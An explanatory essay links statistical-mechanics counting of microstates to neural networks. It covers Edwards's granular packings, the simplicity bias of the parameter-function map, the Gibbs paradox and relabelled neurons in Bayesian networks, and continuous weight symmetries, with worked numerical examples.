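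The probabilities we assign to the energy states of an isolated system don't change over time, whether or not they are equal. There is one good argument for equal weights within an energy level. We can replace the states of a level with combinations of them, and only equal weights stay the same whichever complete set we use, so this form of indifference doesn't depend on coordinates. Still, an isolated system prepared in one state of a level stays in that state, so the argument can't guarantee that a real system will have equal probabilities. *Typicality of thermal equilibrium and thermalization in isolated macroscopic quantum systems* (2015) therefore bases its case for equal weighting on typicality and the experimental record.

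### Counting packings of grains

Sand offers a test of equal weighting outside thermal physics. Grains are too heavy for heat to move them noticeably. A settled heap therefore does not rearrange by itself, as Physics Today's *A thermodynamic theory of granular material endures* (2017) explains. In the late 1980s the physicists Sam Edwards and Robert Oakeshott nevertheless proposed a statistical mechanics of grains. They assumed that all jammed packings, in which the grains hold each other in place, are equally probable at a given volume. Testing this directly seemed to require listing every packing, according to *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022).

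In *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture*, Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2017) studied packings of 64 soft discs in two dimensions without listing every possible packing. Their simulation starts from a random arrangement and moves the discs to reduce their energy until they jam. All the starting arrangements that lead to the same packing form its "basin", and the probability of the packing is proportional to the basin's volume.

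To measure a basin, the computer takes a random walk around the packing and checks at each step whether the arrangement still settles into that packing. Imaginary springs tie the walk to the packing. Very stiff springs confine it to a region of known volume, and the computer finds the basin's full volume by loosening them in stages. The team did this for 365 to 770 packings at each of eight densities, where density is the fraction of the area that the discs cover.

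The total volume divided by the average basin volume gives the number of packings. Random starts find large basins more often, so the average has to correct for this. The team then compared the entropy given by the logarithm of the number of packings with the entropy -Σ p ln p, calculated from the packings' probabilities. For example, if three packings have basins that fill 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the volume, the entropies are 1.10 and 1.04. The two entropies agree only if all the packings are equally probable.

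For the 64 discs, the two entropies were equal at a density of about 0.82. Extrapolation put the point of equality at 0.841 ± 0.003, which matches the density at which packings stop being jammed. At higher densities the packings were not equally probable. Real grains are hard to compress, so ordinary heaps are close to the unjamming density, and the result supports Edwards's hypothesis for them.

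Far above that point, basin volumes are very unequal. Hagh, Liu and Nagel (2026), in *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings and their role in memory formation*, squeezed 67 identical soft spheres to a density of 0.85, beyond the 0.74 of the densest packing of hard spheres. From two billion random starts, they found over ten million packings that came up more than once. Their basins filled more than 98% of the volume, but the largest was over ten million times as large as the smallest they could measure. Small basins were far more numerous than large ones but had almost no combined volume, so a count of packings would be a very poor guide to which ones occur.

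The result also depends on how the computer finds a packing. Bautista and Corwin (2025), in *Numerically Discovered Inherent States are Always Protocol Dependent in Jammed Packings*, moved the discs downhill in small steps and found that the step size could change the final packing. For about 64 particles or more, they judge it practically impossible to identify the right packing reliably. FIRE, the faster method that Martiniani and colleagues used, can jump over low barriers into a neighbouring basin. The equality they found therefore holds for the basins FIRE defines, and it is uncertain whether it would hold for exact downhill motion.

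### Conditions for using the count

An ordinary gas in a sealed container meets four conditions that together make equal weighting a reasonable prior:

1. There is an agreed list of distinct states. Quantum mechanics provides one for a confined system, and cells of equal phase-space volume approximate it at high energies.
2. The dynamics preserve the measure, so equal weights stay equal. Jamming does not meet this condition, since the downhill motion shrinks each basin to a single packing.
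3. The dynamics reach the states. The gas need not visit all of them, but it must explore enough of them, during the experiment, to give the measured quantities their equilibrium values. A glass fails here, because its molecules are stuck in a disordered arrangement and its properties depend on its age.
4. Experiments have tested the predictions. The specific heats of solids, for example, agreed with Planck's equal weights and contradicted the classical ones. Without such tests, the gaps in the theoretical arguments would be a much more serious problem.

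## How is the count carried over to a neural network?

A neural network has no thermal motion to spread it over its configurations, so researchers have to choose a probability distribution over them. They usually choose the one from which the network's random starting weights are drawn before training. Under any such distribution, the number of configurations that share a behaviour, weighted by their probability, gives the prior probability of that behaviour. Researchers determine by experiment which behaviours this prior favours, and they have found a strong preference for simple behaviours in some kinds of network and none in others.

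### From configurations to behaviours

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, define the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each configuration θ to the function f_θ that the network then computes. Let q(θ) be the chosen probability of configuration θ. The induced prior of a function f is the total probability of its configurations:

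P(f) = Σ q(θ), summed over all θ with f_θ = f

If there are M equally probable configurations and g_f of them compute f, then P(f) = g_f/M. For continuous weights, an integral replaces the count.

Now suppose we have training data D. Their probability depends on the network's outputs and not on the weights that produce them, so all the configurations of f have the same likelihood, P(D|f). By Bayes' rule, each has a posterior of q(θ) P(D|f)/P(D). Adding these up over the configurations of f gives

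P(f|D) = P(f) P(D|f) / P(D)

and, if the configurations are equally probable,

P(f|D) = g_f P(D|f) / Σ_h g_h P(D|h)

where h runs over all the functions the network can compute. This is the formula for the probability of an energy level, with the likelihood in place of the Boltzmann factor. In physics, we needed a reason to weight microstates equally before we could call g_i a prior. Here the weighting is given, and the rest is arithmetic. What remains open is why q should be the right distribution, and whether training selects functions with these probabilities. (On the second point, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found that the influence of the starting weights depends on the training method.)

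If the labels in the data are always correct, the likelihood is 1 for functions that fit every example and 0 for the rest. *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) explains that P(D) is then the probability that randomly drawn weights fit all the data, and that each function that fits has a posterior of P(f)/P(D). The data therefore rule out some functions without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain.

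A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs can still fit m independently drawn examples by luck, with probability (1 - ε)^m. Mingard's (2025) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, uses this to approximate the posterior averaged over training sets as proportional to P(f)(1 - ε)^m. With ε = 0.1 and m = 64, (1 - ε)^m is about 0.0012, so a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs would need about 850 times as many configurations as the correct function to be equally probable.

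### A network with 27 configurations

The smallest interesting case is a single unit with two binary inputs, x1 and x2. It outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If w1, w2 and b can each be -1, 0 or 1, there are 27 configurations.

With b = -1, the sum is positive only if both weights and both inputs are 1, so eight of the nine configurations give 0 for every input. With b = 0, the four configurations with no positive weight also give 0 for every input. The constant function 0 therefore has 12 configurations. The constant function 1 has four, since it needs b = 1 and no negative weight. Each of the other 11 configurations computes a different function.

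Suppose we now learn that the correct output for the input (1,1) is 1.

| Function | Configurations | Prior | Posterior | Posterior if all 13 functions had equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 12 | 12/27 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant 1 | 4 | 4/27 | 4/10 | 1/7 |
| Each of the 6 others with output 1 for (1,1) | 1 | 1/27 | 1/10 | 1/7 |
| Each of the 5 others with output 0 for (1,1) | 1 | 1/27 | 0 | 0 |

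Ten configurations fit the observation, and four of them compute the constant function 1. The count also affects predictions for unseen inputs. The probability that (0,0) should give 1 is 6/10 if we weight configurations equally and 3/7 if we weight functions equally.

The example also works with unreliable labels. If a label is wrong with probability ε, the observation has probability ε under constant 0 and 1 - ε under constant 1. Their posteriors are in the ratio 12ε to 4(1 - ε), so constant 0 is still more probable if ε is above 1/4, even though it got the only example wrong. Mingard writes this kind of likelihood as exp(-κ × number of errors), up to a constant factor, with κ = ln((1 - ε)/ε). The number of errors replaces the energy, and κ replaces 1/kT. The two constants are equally probable at κ = ln 3, which was also the balance point of the earlier two-level system, because the ratio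 of the counts is again three.

Some features of this prior come from arbitrary choices. Constant 0 has more configurations than constant 1 only because a sum of exactly zero gives the output 0. The unit can't compute "not both inputs" because that would need a larger b, such as 1.5. If we drew each parameter as 0 with probability 1/2 and as 1 or -1 with probability 1/4 each, the function that copies x1 would become four times as probable as "both inputs", although each would still have one configuration.

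### A dictionary between heat and learning

The correspondence of LaMont and Wiggins covers more than the prior. Applied to a network, its main entries are:

| Thermodynamics | Bayesian inference | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Density of states | Prior | Distribution over configurations |
| Energy of a state | Average of -ln(probability of an observation) | Training loss |
| Inverse temperature, 1/kT | Number of observations, N | Number of training examples |
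| Partition function | Evidence | Average of exp(-N × loss) over the prior |
| Free energy | -ln(evidence)/N | The same, for the training data |
| Average energy | Loss when predicting a left-out observation | Loss on new examples |

In a classical gas, each direction of motion contributes kT/2 to the average energy. In a statistical model where different parameter values always give different predictions, each parameter adds about 1/(2N) to the loss on new data when N, the number of training examples, is large. This is the same formula with 1/N in place of kT. But a neural network is not such a model, because different parameter values can give the same function.

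Other entries match only in form. LaMont and Wiggins point out that physicists measure a density of states, whereas statisticians choose a prior. Someone who gave hydrogen's upper level two microstates instead of three would predict the wrong proportions of atoms in each level, and an astronomer's measurements could reveal the mistake. No similar measurement can show that a distribution over weights is correct.

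The temperature entry is also inexact. Cooling a gas doesn't change the energies of its microstates, but each new training example changes the loss of nearly every configuration. LaMont and Wiggins treat the data like frozen-in irregularities in a material and average over possible datasets. Since the number of observations, N, is a whole number, they also replace derivatives with respect to temperature with differences between N and N - 1 observations. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe instead defines the inverse temperature as the power to which the likelihood is raised. This power can vary continuously, but only a value of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference.

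### Measuring the prior of random networks

Realistic networks have far too many configurations to list, but we can draw some at random. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this in 2018 for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one binary output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations of values, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and about 3 × 10^38 functions are possible. The team drew 10^10 configurations from one distribution and 10^7 from each of several others, and counted how often each function appeared.

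Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas even 10^10 draws would almost certainly contain no repeats if every function were equally probable. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), where 89 is the natural logarithm of the number of possible functions. This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes how often different words occur in a text. Drawing the weights from a normal or a uniform distribution gave nearly the same curve.

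If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolated, because 10^10 draws can cover only the first ten or so orders of magnitude. Mingard tested the law on a problem small enough to observe the whole range, in which random networks sorted 20 inputs into two classes. There are only about a million ways to do this, and their frequencies in 10^8 draws followed the law for nearly all of them. The law held for fully connected and convolutional networks, transformers and networks that process graphs, except for the few most probable functions.

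Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity, mainly with the Lempel-Ziv method, to find out which functions were common. The method counts the distinct patterns that a compression algorithm has to store when it reads the string of outputs in both directions. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a typical random string scores high. In a sample of 10^8 configurations, every high-probability function had low complexity. Results were similar with other measures, including the length of a function's shortest logical formula and the fraction of inputs where changing one bit changes the output.

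A simple function is far more probable than any particular complex function, but this does not mean that most random networks compute very simple functions, because there are many more complex ones. Under Zipf's law, the 2 × 10^19 most common functions together have only half of the total probability. The rest belongs to functions so rare that we would never expect to see the same one twice.

The evidence P(D) gives an idea of the bias on real data. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 10,000 images of handwritten digits, labelled each by whether the digit was below five, and estimated the probability that random weights would get every label right. They used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. They then applied a theorem from "PAC-Bayes" theory. With probability at least 1 - δ over the choice of m training examples, the expected error ε of a function drawn from the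 posterior satisfies

-ln(1 - ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(D)) + ln(2m/δ))/(m - 1)

For a convolutional network, the bound was 13.4%, and the network's error after ordinary training was 2.3%. The bound implies that P(D) was roughly 10^-600, far higher than the probability of about 10^-3010 that a labelling chosen uniformly at random would match the labels. The theorem covers functions drawn from the posterior, so it does not strictly guarantee anything about a network trained in the usual way.

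### A network that represents logical formulas

Mingard also studied a network whose configurations can in principle be counted exactly. Its first-layer weights can only be -1, 0 or 1, and each hidden neuron computes whether a clause such as "x1 is 1 and x3 is 0" is true. A weight of 1 requires an input to be 1, a weight of -1 requires it to be 0, and a weight of 0 ignores it. The output neuron computes whether at least one clause is true, and a coin flip determines whether to reverse the answer. A function's complexity is the fewest total conditions in any set of clauses that computes it.

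With four inputs there are 65,536 possible functions. Mingard found all but 631 of them in 10^8 random draws, and the constant functions were the most common. Constants become so common as the number of inputs, n, grows because each input pattern satisfies more clauses on average. A random clause is true for a given pattern with probability (2/3)^n, since each weight has a two-in-three chance of being compatible with it. The narrowest network that can compute every function has 2^(n-1) hidden neurons, so a pattern satisfies (4/3)^n/2 clauses on average. For ten inputs this is about nine, so nearly every pattern satisfies at least one clause and the output is nearly always the same.

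Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, is at the other extreme. With four inputs, it needs eight different clauses that each mention all four inputs, because changing any input changes the answer. In the narrowest network, which has eight hidden neurons, only the order of the clauses can vary. Parity's prior is therefore 8!/3^32, or about 2 × 10^-11, so we would not expect to see it in 10^8 draws.

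The prior also affects what the network can learn. Mingard used a random walk to draw configurations of a seven-input network from an approximate posterior. The network could eventually learn the parity of up to four of the inputs. For the parity of six or seven, it never did better than chance on new inputs, even when trained on 96 of the 128 possible inputs. Mingard then added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which in this network is roughly a penalty on the number of conditions. Weight decay multiplies the posterior of a function of complexity K by about exp(-λK), where λ is the strength of the penalty. It made simple targets easier to learn but did not help with high-order parity.

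### Why would simple functions have more configurations?

Part of the reason is that a simple function can leave some of a network's weights free. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its other weights have no effect and can take any value. Suppose a network has one input and four hidden neurons. Each neuron has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight, and each of these three values can be -1, 0 or 1. An unused neuron has at least nine possible settings. A function that needs only one neuron has at least 4 × 9^3 = 2,916 configurations, while one that needs four different neurons may have only the 24 that come from reordering them.

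In *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018) counted the different functions this network can compute. It has 3^12 = 531,441 configurations. If reordering neurons were the only way to get the same function twice, there would be 27,405 functions. They compared outputs at 1,001 points between -1 and 1 and found only 277 different functions with ReLU neurons, 321 with tanh neurons and 2,121 with sigmoid neurons. (Tanh and the sigmoid are smooth S-shaped functions. Tanh has outputs between -1 and 1, and the sigmoid between 0 and 1.) So most of the duplication depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function inside each neuron.

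The freedom of unused neurons also matters in larger networks. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and others that functions a narrow network can compute occupy a disproportionately large part of a wide network's parameter space. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which functions that change slowly with the weights are favoured because a large region of configurations computes nearly the same thing.

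Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on a more general argument, known as the coding theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f. Someone who knows the network's design and the distribution over weights could, in principle, calculate the probability of every function. They could then assign short codewords to probable functions and long ones to improbable functions, using about log2(1/P(f)) bits for f. A program that reconstructs the code and looks up the codeword would print f. Therefore

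K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + c, or P(f) ≤ 2^(c - K(f))

where c is the length of the part of the program that describes the network and the code. If a function has a probability of one in a million, its complexity is at most about 20 bits plus c. Because nobody can compute K(f) in general, Valle Pérez and colleagues use P(f) ≤ 2^(-aK + b) in practice, where K is a substitute such as Lempel-Ziv complexity and a and b are constants for the network.

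The argument requires a nonlinear map that is simple compared with its outputs. The map must have many possible outputs, and far more configurations than outputs. It also must not produce mainly pseudorandom strings, which come from short programs but look complex to a compression algorithm.

Even then, the theorem shows only that probable functions are simple. A simple function can still be improbable, like parity, which a very short program can compute. As Louis notes, the bound also permits a uniform prior, so it cannot show that a network has any bias. For functions of only 128 bits, a program that describes the network could easily be longer than the function, and then the bound rules out nothing once c is included. The evidence for a bias in these small networks therefore comes from sampling.

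### Activation functions and the size of the weights

The 2018 experiments could not separate the simplicity bias from other properties of networks, because changing the distribution of the weights hardly changed the bias. Tanh neurons made it possible to separate them. Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis sampled a ten-layer tanh network with seven binary inputs and 40 neurons per layer as they increased the typical size of the weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8.

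At σ_w = 1, the probability of a function with complexity K falls roughly as 2^-K, while the number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that nearly all random networks compute one. The team also trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. For simple targets, the network with larger weights made many more errors on the remaining inputs. For very complex targets, both did badly.

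When the weights are small, a tanh neuron mostly operates on the nearly straight middle part of its curve. Large weights push it towards the flat ends, where it behaves like a switch, and many layers of switches can turn a slight difference between two inputs into completely different outputs. A ReLU neuron does not change in this way, because multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number without changing the shape of the function.

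Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found the same contrast in networks with continuous inputs. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and measured its complexity by how quickly the output varied from point to point. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Width made no difference. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size, removed the effect of large weights.

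Teney and colleagues also built a network without this bias. It adds up waves of fixed frequencies, and its adjustable weights set only the waves' heights and positions. Random weights therefore give every frequency equal influence, and the resulting functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network barely generalises to new inputs.

A strongly uneven prior is not enough for good generalisation either. Mingard describes a prior in which the outputs for any two different inputs have the same correlation. It can follow Zipf's law closely but contains no information about which inputs resemble each other, so it is little help in predicting the outputs for new ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats the idea that good solutions occupy a large volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, but this follows only if the function to be learned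 is simple. Teney and colleagues found that a network biased towards higher complexity can do better on more complex tasks, such as modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders).

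## Should relabelled copies of a network be counted separately?

Relabelled copies of a network differ only in the order of its hidden neurons. If every behaviour has the same number of copies, counting them separately does not change the prior. But a configuration with two identical neurons has only half as many copies as one whose neurons all differ. Physicists faced a similar problem, known as the Gibbs paradox, with identical molecules.

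### The Gibbs paradox

Suppose a partition divides a box into equal halves, each containing a gas at the same temperature and pressure. If the gases are different, removing the partition lets them mix, and the entropy rises by nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. In the 1870s the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs noted that this rise is the same however similar the two gases are. But if both halves contain the same gas, the entropy does not rise.

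Counting labelled molecules gives the wrong entropy change for a single gas. Removing the partition doubles the volume available to each of the N molecules, so the phase-space volume grows by a factor of 2^N and the calculated entropy rises by Nk ln 2, or nR ln 2. But putting the partition back restores the original temperature, pressure and volume on each side, so the entropy cannot have changed.

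The usual remedy is to divide the phase-space volume by N!, the number of ways to rearrange N molecules. We divide by (N/2)! for each half of the box before removing the partition, and by N! for the whole box afterwards. The volume then grows by a factor of only 2^N (N/2)!²/N!, or about √(πN/2). For 10^22 molecules, the logarithm of this factor is about 26, compared with 7 × 10^21 without the division.

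Textbooks usually justify the division by N! with quantum mechanics. Exchanging two identical particles changes nothing measurable, so the two arrangements count as one state. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argues that the division never needed quantum mechanics. Heat measurements on a closed container show how entropy depends on temperature and volume, but they leave a function of N undetermined. If we also require that twice as much gas has twice the entropy, this function must contain the term -N ln N. Dividing by N! supplies this term, because ln N! is approximately N ln N - N.

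Jaynes argues that the right count depends on which distinctions the experimenter can control. He imagines two kinds of argon that differ only in whether they dissolve in "Whifnium", an undiscovered element. Today's chemists correctly say that mixing two samples of argon leaves the entropy unchanged. Once Whifnium is available, they can make a piston that lets one kind through while the other pushes against it. With half a mole of each kind at 300 kelvin, this piston yields about 860 joules of work, and a second piston for the other kind yields the same amount. The chemists must now say that mixing the two kinds raises the entropy by nR ln 2, even if every atom moves exactly as it did before the discovery.

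### Two particles in two boxes

In the smallest case, two particles can each be in the left or the right box. If the particles have labels, there are four arrangements, two of which have one particle in each box. If we record only the number in each box (the occupation numbers), those two count as one, so there are three arrangements.

| | Both left | One in each | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled particles, equal weights | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
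| Occupation numbers, equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Dividing the first row's counts of 1, 2 and 1 by N!, here 2!, gives 1/2, 1 and 1/2. The probabilities stay the same, so this does not produce the second row. The division matters only when we compare different numbers of particles, as with the two halves of the box. Using occupation numbers does change the probabilities, because it removes the extra weight of the arrangements in which the particles are in different places.

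Photons follow the second row if each box is a single quantum state and the two states have equal energy. Electrons follow neither row, because two of them cannot share a state. But half of an ordinary container has a vast number of quantum states. Even if it had only 1,000, two identical particles that can share states would have 500,500 arrangements with both on the left, 1,000,000 with one on each side and 500,500 with both on the right. The probabilities are 0.2501, 0.4998 and 0.2501, almost the same as for labelled particles. The two ways of counting give noticeably different probabilities only when particles often share a state.

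### Relabelled neurons

Some activation functions allow further copies besides the M! orderings of a layer of M neurons. Tanh is an odd function, meaning that tanh(-z) = -tanh(z), so

a tanh(wx + b) = (-a) tanh(-wx - b)

We can reverse the signs of all of a tanh neuron's weights and its bias without changing the network's output. Each of the M neurons allows this independently, which gives another factor of 2^M. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, calculate that a single layer of 128 tanh neurons has 1.31 × 10^254 copies of a typical configuration. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) shows that if a network has one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, no other configurations of it have the same behaviour.

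This enormous factor has no effect on the posterior if all behaviours share it. Let g_f = C r_f, where C = M! 2^M and r_f is the number of configurations of f that are not copies of each other. Then

P(f|D) = C r_f P(D|f) / Σ_h C r_h P(D|h) = r_f P(D|f) / Σ_h r_h P(D|h)

Wiese and colleagues use the same cancellation for continuous weights. They show that, apart from a negligible set of exceptional configurations, one representative of each set of copies is enough to calculate the network's predictions. This result requires a prior that gives all copies the same probability, such as a normal distribution with the same spread for every weight. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that priors with different spreads for different weights can give the copies different probabilities.

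The factor matters again when the number of neurons changes, just as N! matters when the number of particles in a gas changes. Suppose we compare a network of four tanh neurons with one of eight by their evidence, P(D). An integral over all configurations already includes every copy. But if we estimate the integral from the region around one good configuration, we have to multiply the estimate by 4! × 2^4 = 384 for the smaller network and by 8! × 2^8, or about 10 million, for the larger one. Leaving out these factors would bias the comparison towards the smaller network by a factor of nearly 27,000.

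### When the factor does not cancel

Some configurations have fewer copies, and the orbit-stabiliser theorem says how many. The orbit of a configuration under reordering is the set of its distinct copies. Its stabiliser is the set of reorderings that leave it exactly as it was. The theorem states that

number of distinct copies = M! / (number of reorderings in the stabiliser)

According to *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025), the stabiliser consists of the reorderings that move neurons only within blocks of identical neurons. If the blocks have sizes k_1, k_2 and so on, there are M!/(k_1! k_2! ...) copies. Boltzmann counted complexions with the same formula. Two identical neurons halve the number of copies, and three divide it by six. With tanh, a neuron whose weights and bias are zero also halves the number, because reversing its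 signs changes nothing.

Suppose each of two hidden neurons has only two possible settings, A and B. The configurations are AA, AB, BA and BB, like the labelled particles in two boxes, and AB and BA compute the same function. If A and B contribute different functions, and we draw each neuron's setting independently with equal probability, the three possible behaviours have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. So we must count AB and BA separately if we want the prior that random initialisation induces. Giving equal probability to each unordered pair would make all three behaviours equally probable, but that is a different prior rather than a correction of the first. Physicists use experiments to determine which way of counting is right, whereas for a network it follows from the distribution we chose for the weights.

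This also explains why reordering alone would have left 27,405 functions in the four-neuron network of Szymanski, McCane and Albert. Each neuron has 27 possible settings, and dividing the 27^4 configurations by 4! gives only about 22,143. That division would be correct if every configuration had 24 copies, but about 21% have at least two identical neurons and therefore fewer copies. Szymanski and colleagues correct for this with Burnside's lemma, by which the number of orbits equals the average number of configurations that a reordering leaves unchanged. The identity leaves all 27^4 unchanged, each of the six swaps of two neurons leaves 27^3, and each of the other 17 reorderings leaves 27^2 or 27. The average over all 24 is 27,405.

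The prior does not necessarily penalise behaviours that identical neurons can produce, because such behaviours often have other configurations too. Take two ReLU neurons without biases. Each has an incoming weight of -1, 0 or 1 and an outgoing weight of 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine settings per neuron and 81 configurations. The function |x| needs one neuron for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs, which gives two configurations. Two identical neurons can compute 2 ReLU(x) in only one configuration, but a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 2 can also compute it while the other is silent. A neuron is silent if either of its weights is zero, which is true of five of the nine settings. Either neuron can be the silent one, so this adds ten configurations.

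| Function | Configurations | Probability | Unordered configurations | Probability if these have equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ReLU(x) | 11 | 0.136 | 6 | 0.133 |
| \|x\| | 2 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.022 |

The freedom of the silent neuron outweighs the missing copy, and whether we count relabelled copies separately hardly affects the result.

In most networks, identical neurons are too rare to matter. If each of 1,000 neurons has 100 incoming weights drawn at random from -1, 0 and 1, the probability that any two have the same incoming weights is about 10^-42. With continuous weights, the probability is zero. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) therefore treats all the reorderings as equally probable, except when the weights can take very few values.

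Redundant neurons remain important in large networks. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies a ReLU network with more hidden neurons than the function requires. The extra neurons either share a necessary neuron's contribution to the output or contribute nothing. If the function needs two neurons and the network has four, there are 14 ways to assign the four to the two so that each necessary neuron has at least one. A function that needs all four has 4! = 24 assignments, so counting assignments alone would favour the more complex function. But neurons that share a contribution can divide it in any proportion, even when a penalty on large weights fixes each neuron's scale. With that penalty, each of the 14 assignments contains infinitely many configurations, while each of the 24 contains only one.

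### What researchers do about the copies

A Bayesian neural network bases its predictions on the posterior over configurations rather than a single trained configuration. Relabelled copies give this posterior many equally high peaks, or modes. Researchers have tried removing the copies, averaging over them and ignoring them.

One way to remove relabelled copies is to require the neurons to be in a fixed order, for instance by the size of their biases. Javid, Handley and colleagues (2020), in *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks*, built an ordering into some of their priors for small networks that predict house prices. With continuous weights and a prior that treats all neurons alike, ordering the neurons does not change the induced prior over behaviours, because every behaviour loses the same fraction of its configurations. Ordering can change the induced prior when weights are discrete,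 because configurations with identical neurons have fewer copies to remove.

In *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022) tested a different constraint, on the matrix of incoming weights. Their network had two hidden neurons and nine parameters, and it learned to separate two classes of points from 220 noisy examples. The constraint reduced the number of prominent modes they found from 14 to two, and the predictions did not appear to change. The two remaining modes were not copies of each other, because one fitted the training data better and the other did better on new data.

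*A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) cites a conjecture that only one mode remains once relabelled copies are removed. The two modes that Yallup and colleagues found are a counterexample for very small networks, and Wiese and colleagues found three modes in a network with three hidden neurons. The conjecture may still hold for wide networks.

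Averaging over relabelled copies helps with a problem in variational inference, a method that approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, often one with a single peak. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, found that if two copies are close together, this peak can settle between them. Their example is the network ReLU(w_1 x) + ReLU(w_2 x), trained on data from the function α|x|. The weights (α, -α) and (-α, α) give identical outputs and fit the data perfectly, but their average is (0, 0), where the output is always zero.

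Gelberg and colleagues avoid this by fitting an average over all reorderings of the approximate distribution. They estimate this average from a random sample of reorderings. On handwritten digits, the method raised the accuracy of a network with 30 hidden neurons from 95.43% to 95.55%. With five hidden neurons, the gain was only 0.03 percentage points, about the size of the variation between runs.

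The simplest option is to do nothing about the copies. Wiese and colleagues sample the posterior with random walks, called chains, and let each chain settle near whichever copy it reaches. They ran 1,274 independent chains and kept one sample from each. In 16 of 18 comparisons, across nine datasets and two network sizes, predictions from these samples were at least as good as those from the same number of samples in one long chain, though many of the differences were small. The larger network had 2.58 × 10^54 copies of a typical configuration, but its predictions stabilized within the 1,274 samples.

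The number of chains came from a bound that guarantees at least a 99% chance of finding all three modes, if a chain reaches them with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The bound is very cautious. The probability that n chains all miss the rarest mode is 0.92^n, so 56 chains would be enough for the same guarantee. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities in advance.

Rügamer tested whether chains move between copies, using networks with 5 to 40 hidden neurons. On average, a chain switched to a different ordering less than once. This doesn't harm the predictions, because all the copies predict the same thing, but it can matter for methods that use the weights directly. In an experiment where a network learned one task after another, differences between equivalent configurations distorted the estimates of which weights mattered for earlier tasks, and correcting for this helped the network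 adapt.

Missing a mode that behaves differently is a more serious problem. Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers independently, compared their predictions, and found no sign that any two had learned the same function. Relabelling therefore cannot explain the differences between them. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) constructed configurations of a ReLU network that fit the training data equally well but make different predictions for new inputs. A chain that stays near one of these configurations would underestimate how uncertain the predictions are, even after the relabelled copies are removed.

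## Why does counting fail when the symmetries are continuous?

Reordering neurons produces a finite number of configurations with the same behaviour. Many networks also have symmetries that involve a continuously adjustable number, which give each behaviour infinitely many configurations. Counting then gives infinity for every behaviour, so we can compare behaviours only with a measure, a rule that assigns a size to regions of a continuous space. The comparison depends on which measure we choose, even for a network with two weights.

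### Rescaling a neuron and inserting a matrix

The ReLU has a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weight and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so if we also divide its outgoing weight by c, the network's behaviour stays the same. In the earlier two-neuron example, one neuron had w = 3, b = -6 and a = -1. With c = 2 these become 6, -12 and -1/2, and for x = 4 the neuron contributes -6 either way. Each neuron can have its own c. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to any activation function with σ(cz) = c^p σ(z), where we divide the outgoing weight by c^p.

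Linear layers allow much more. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a matrix W_1 and the result by a matrix W_2, with no activation function in between. If there are h hidden units, then for any invertible h × h matrix G

(W_2 G^-1)(G W_1) = W_2 W_1

G has h² entries, so with 100 hidden units the weights can move in 10,000 independent directions without changing the behaviour. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) test sampling methods on linear networks with layers of equal size. Adding layers to such a network does not change which functions it can compute, but a network with one layer has exactly one best configuration for their task, while a network with two or more has infinitely many. The infinity comes from how the network represents the function rather than from the function itself.

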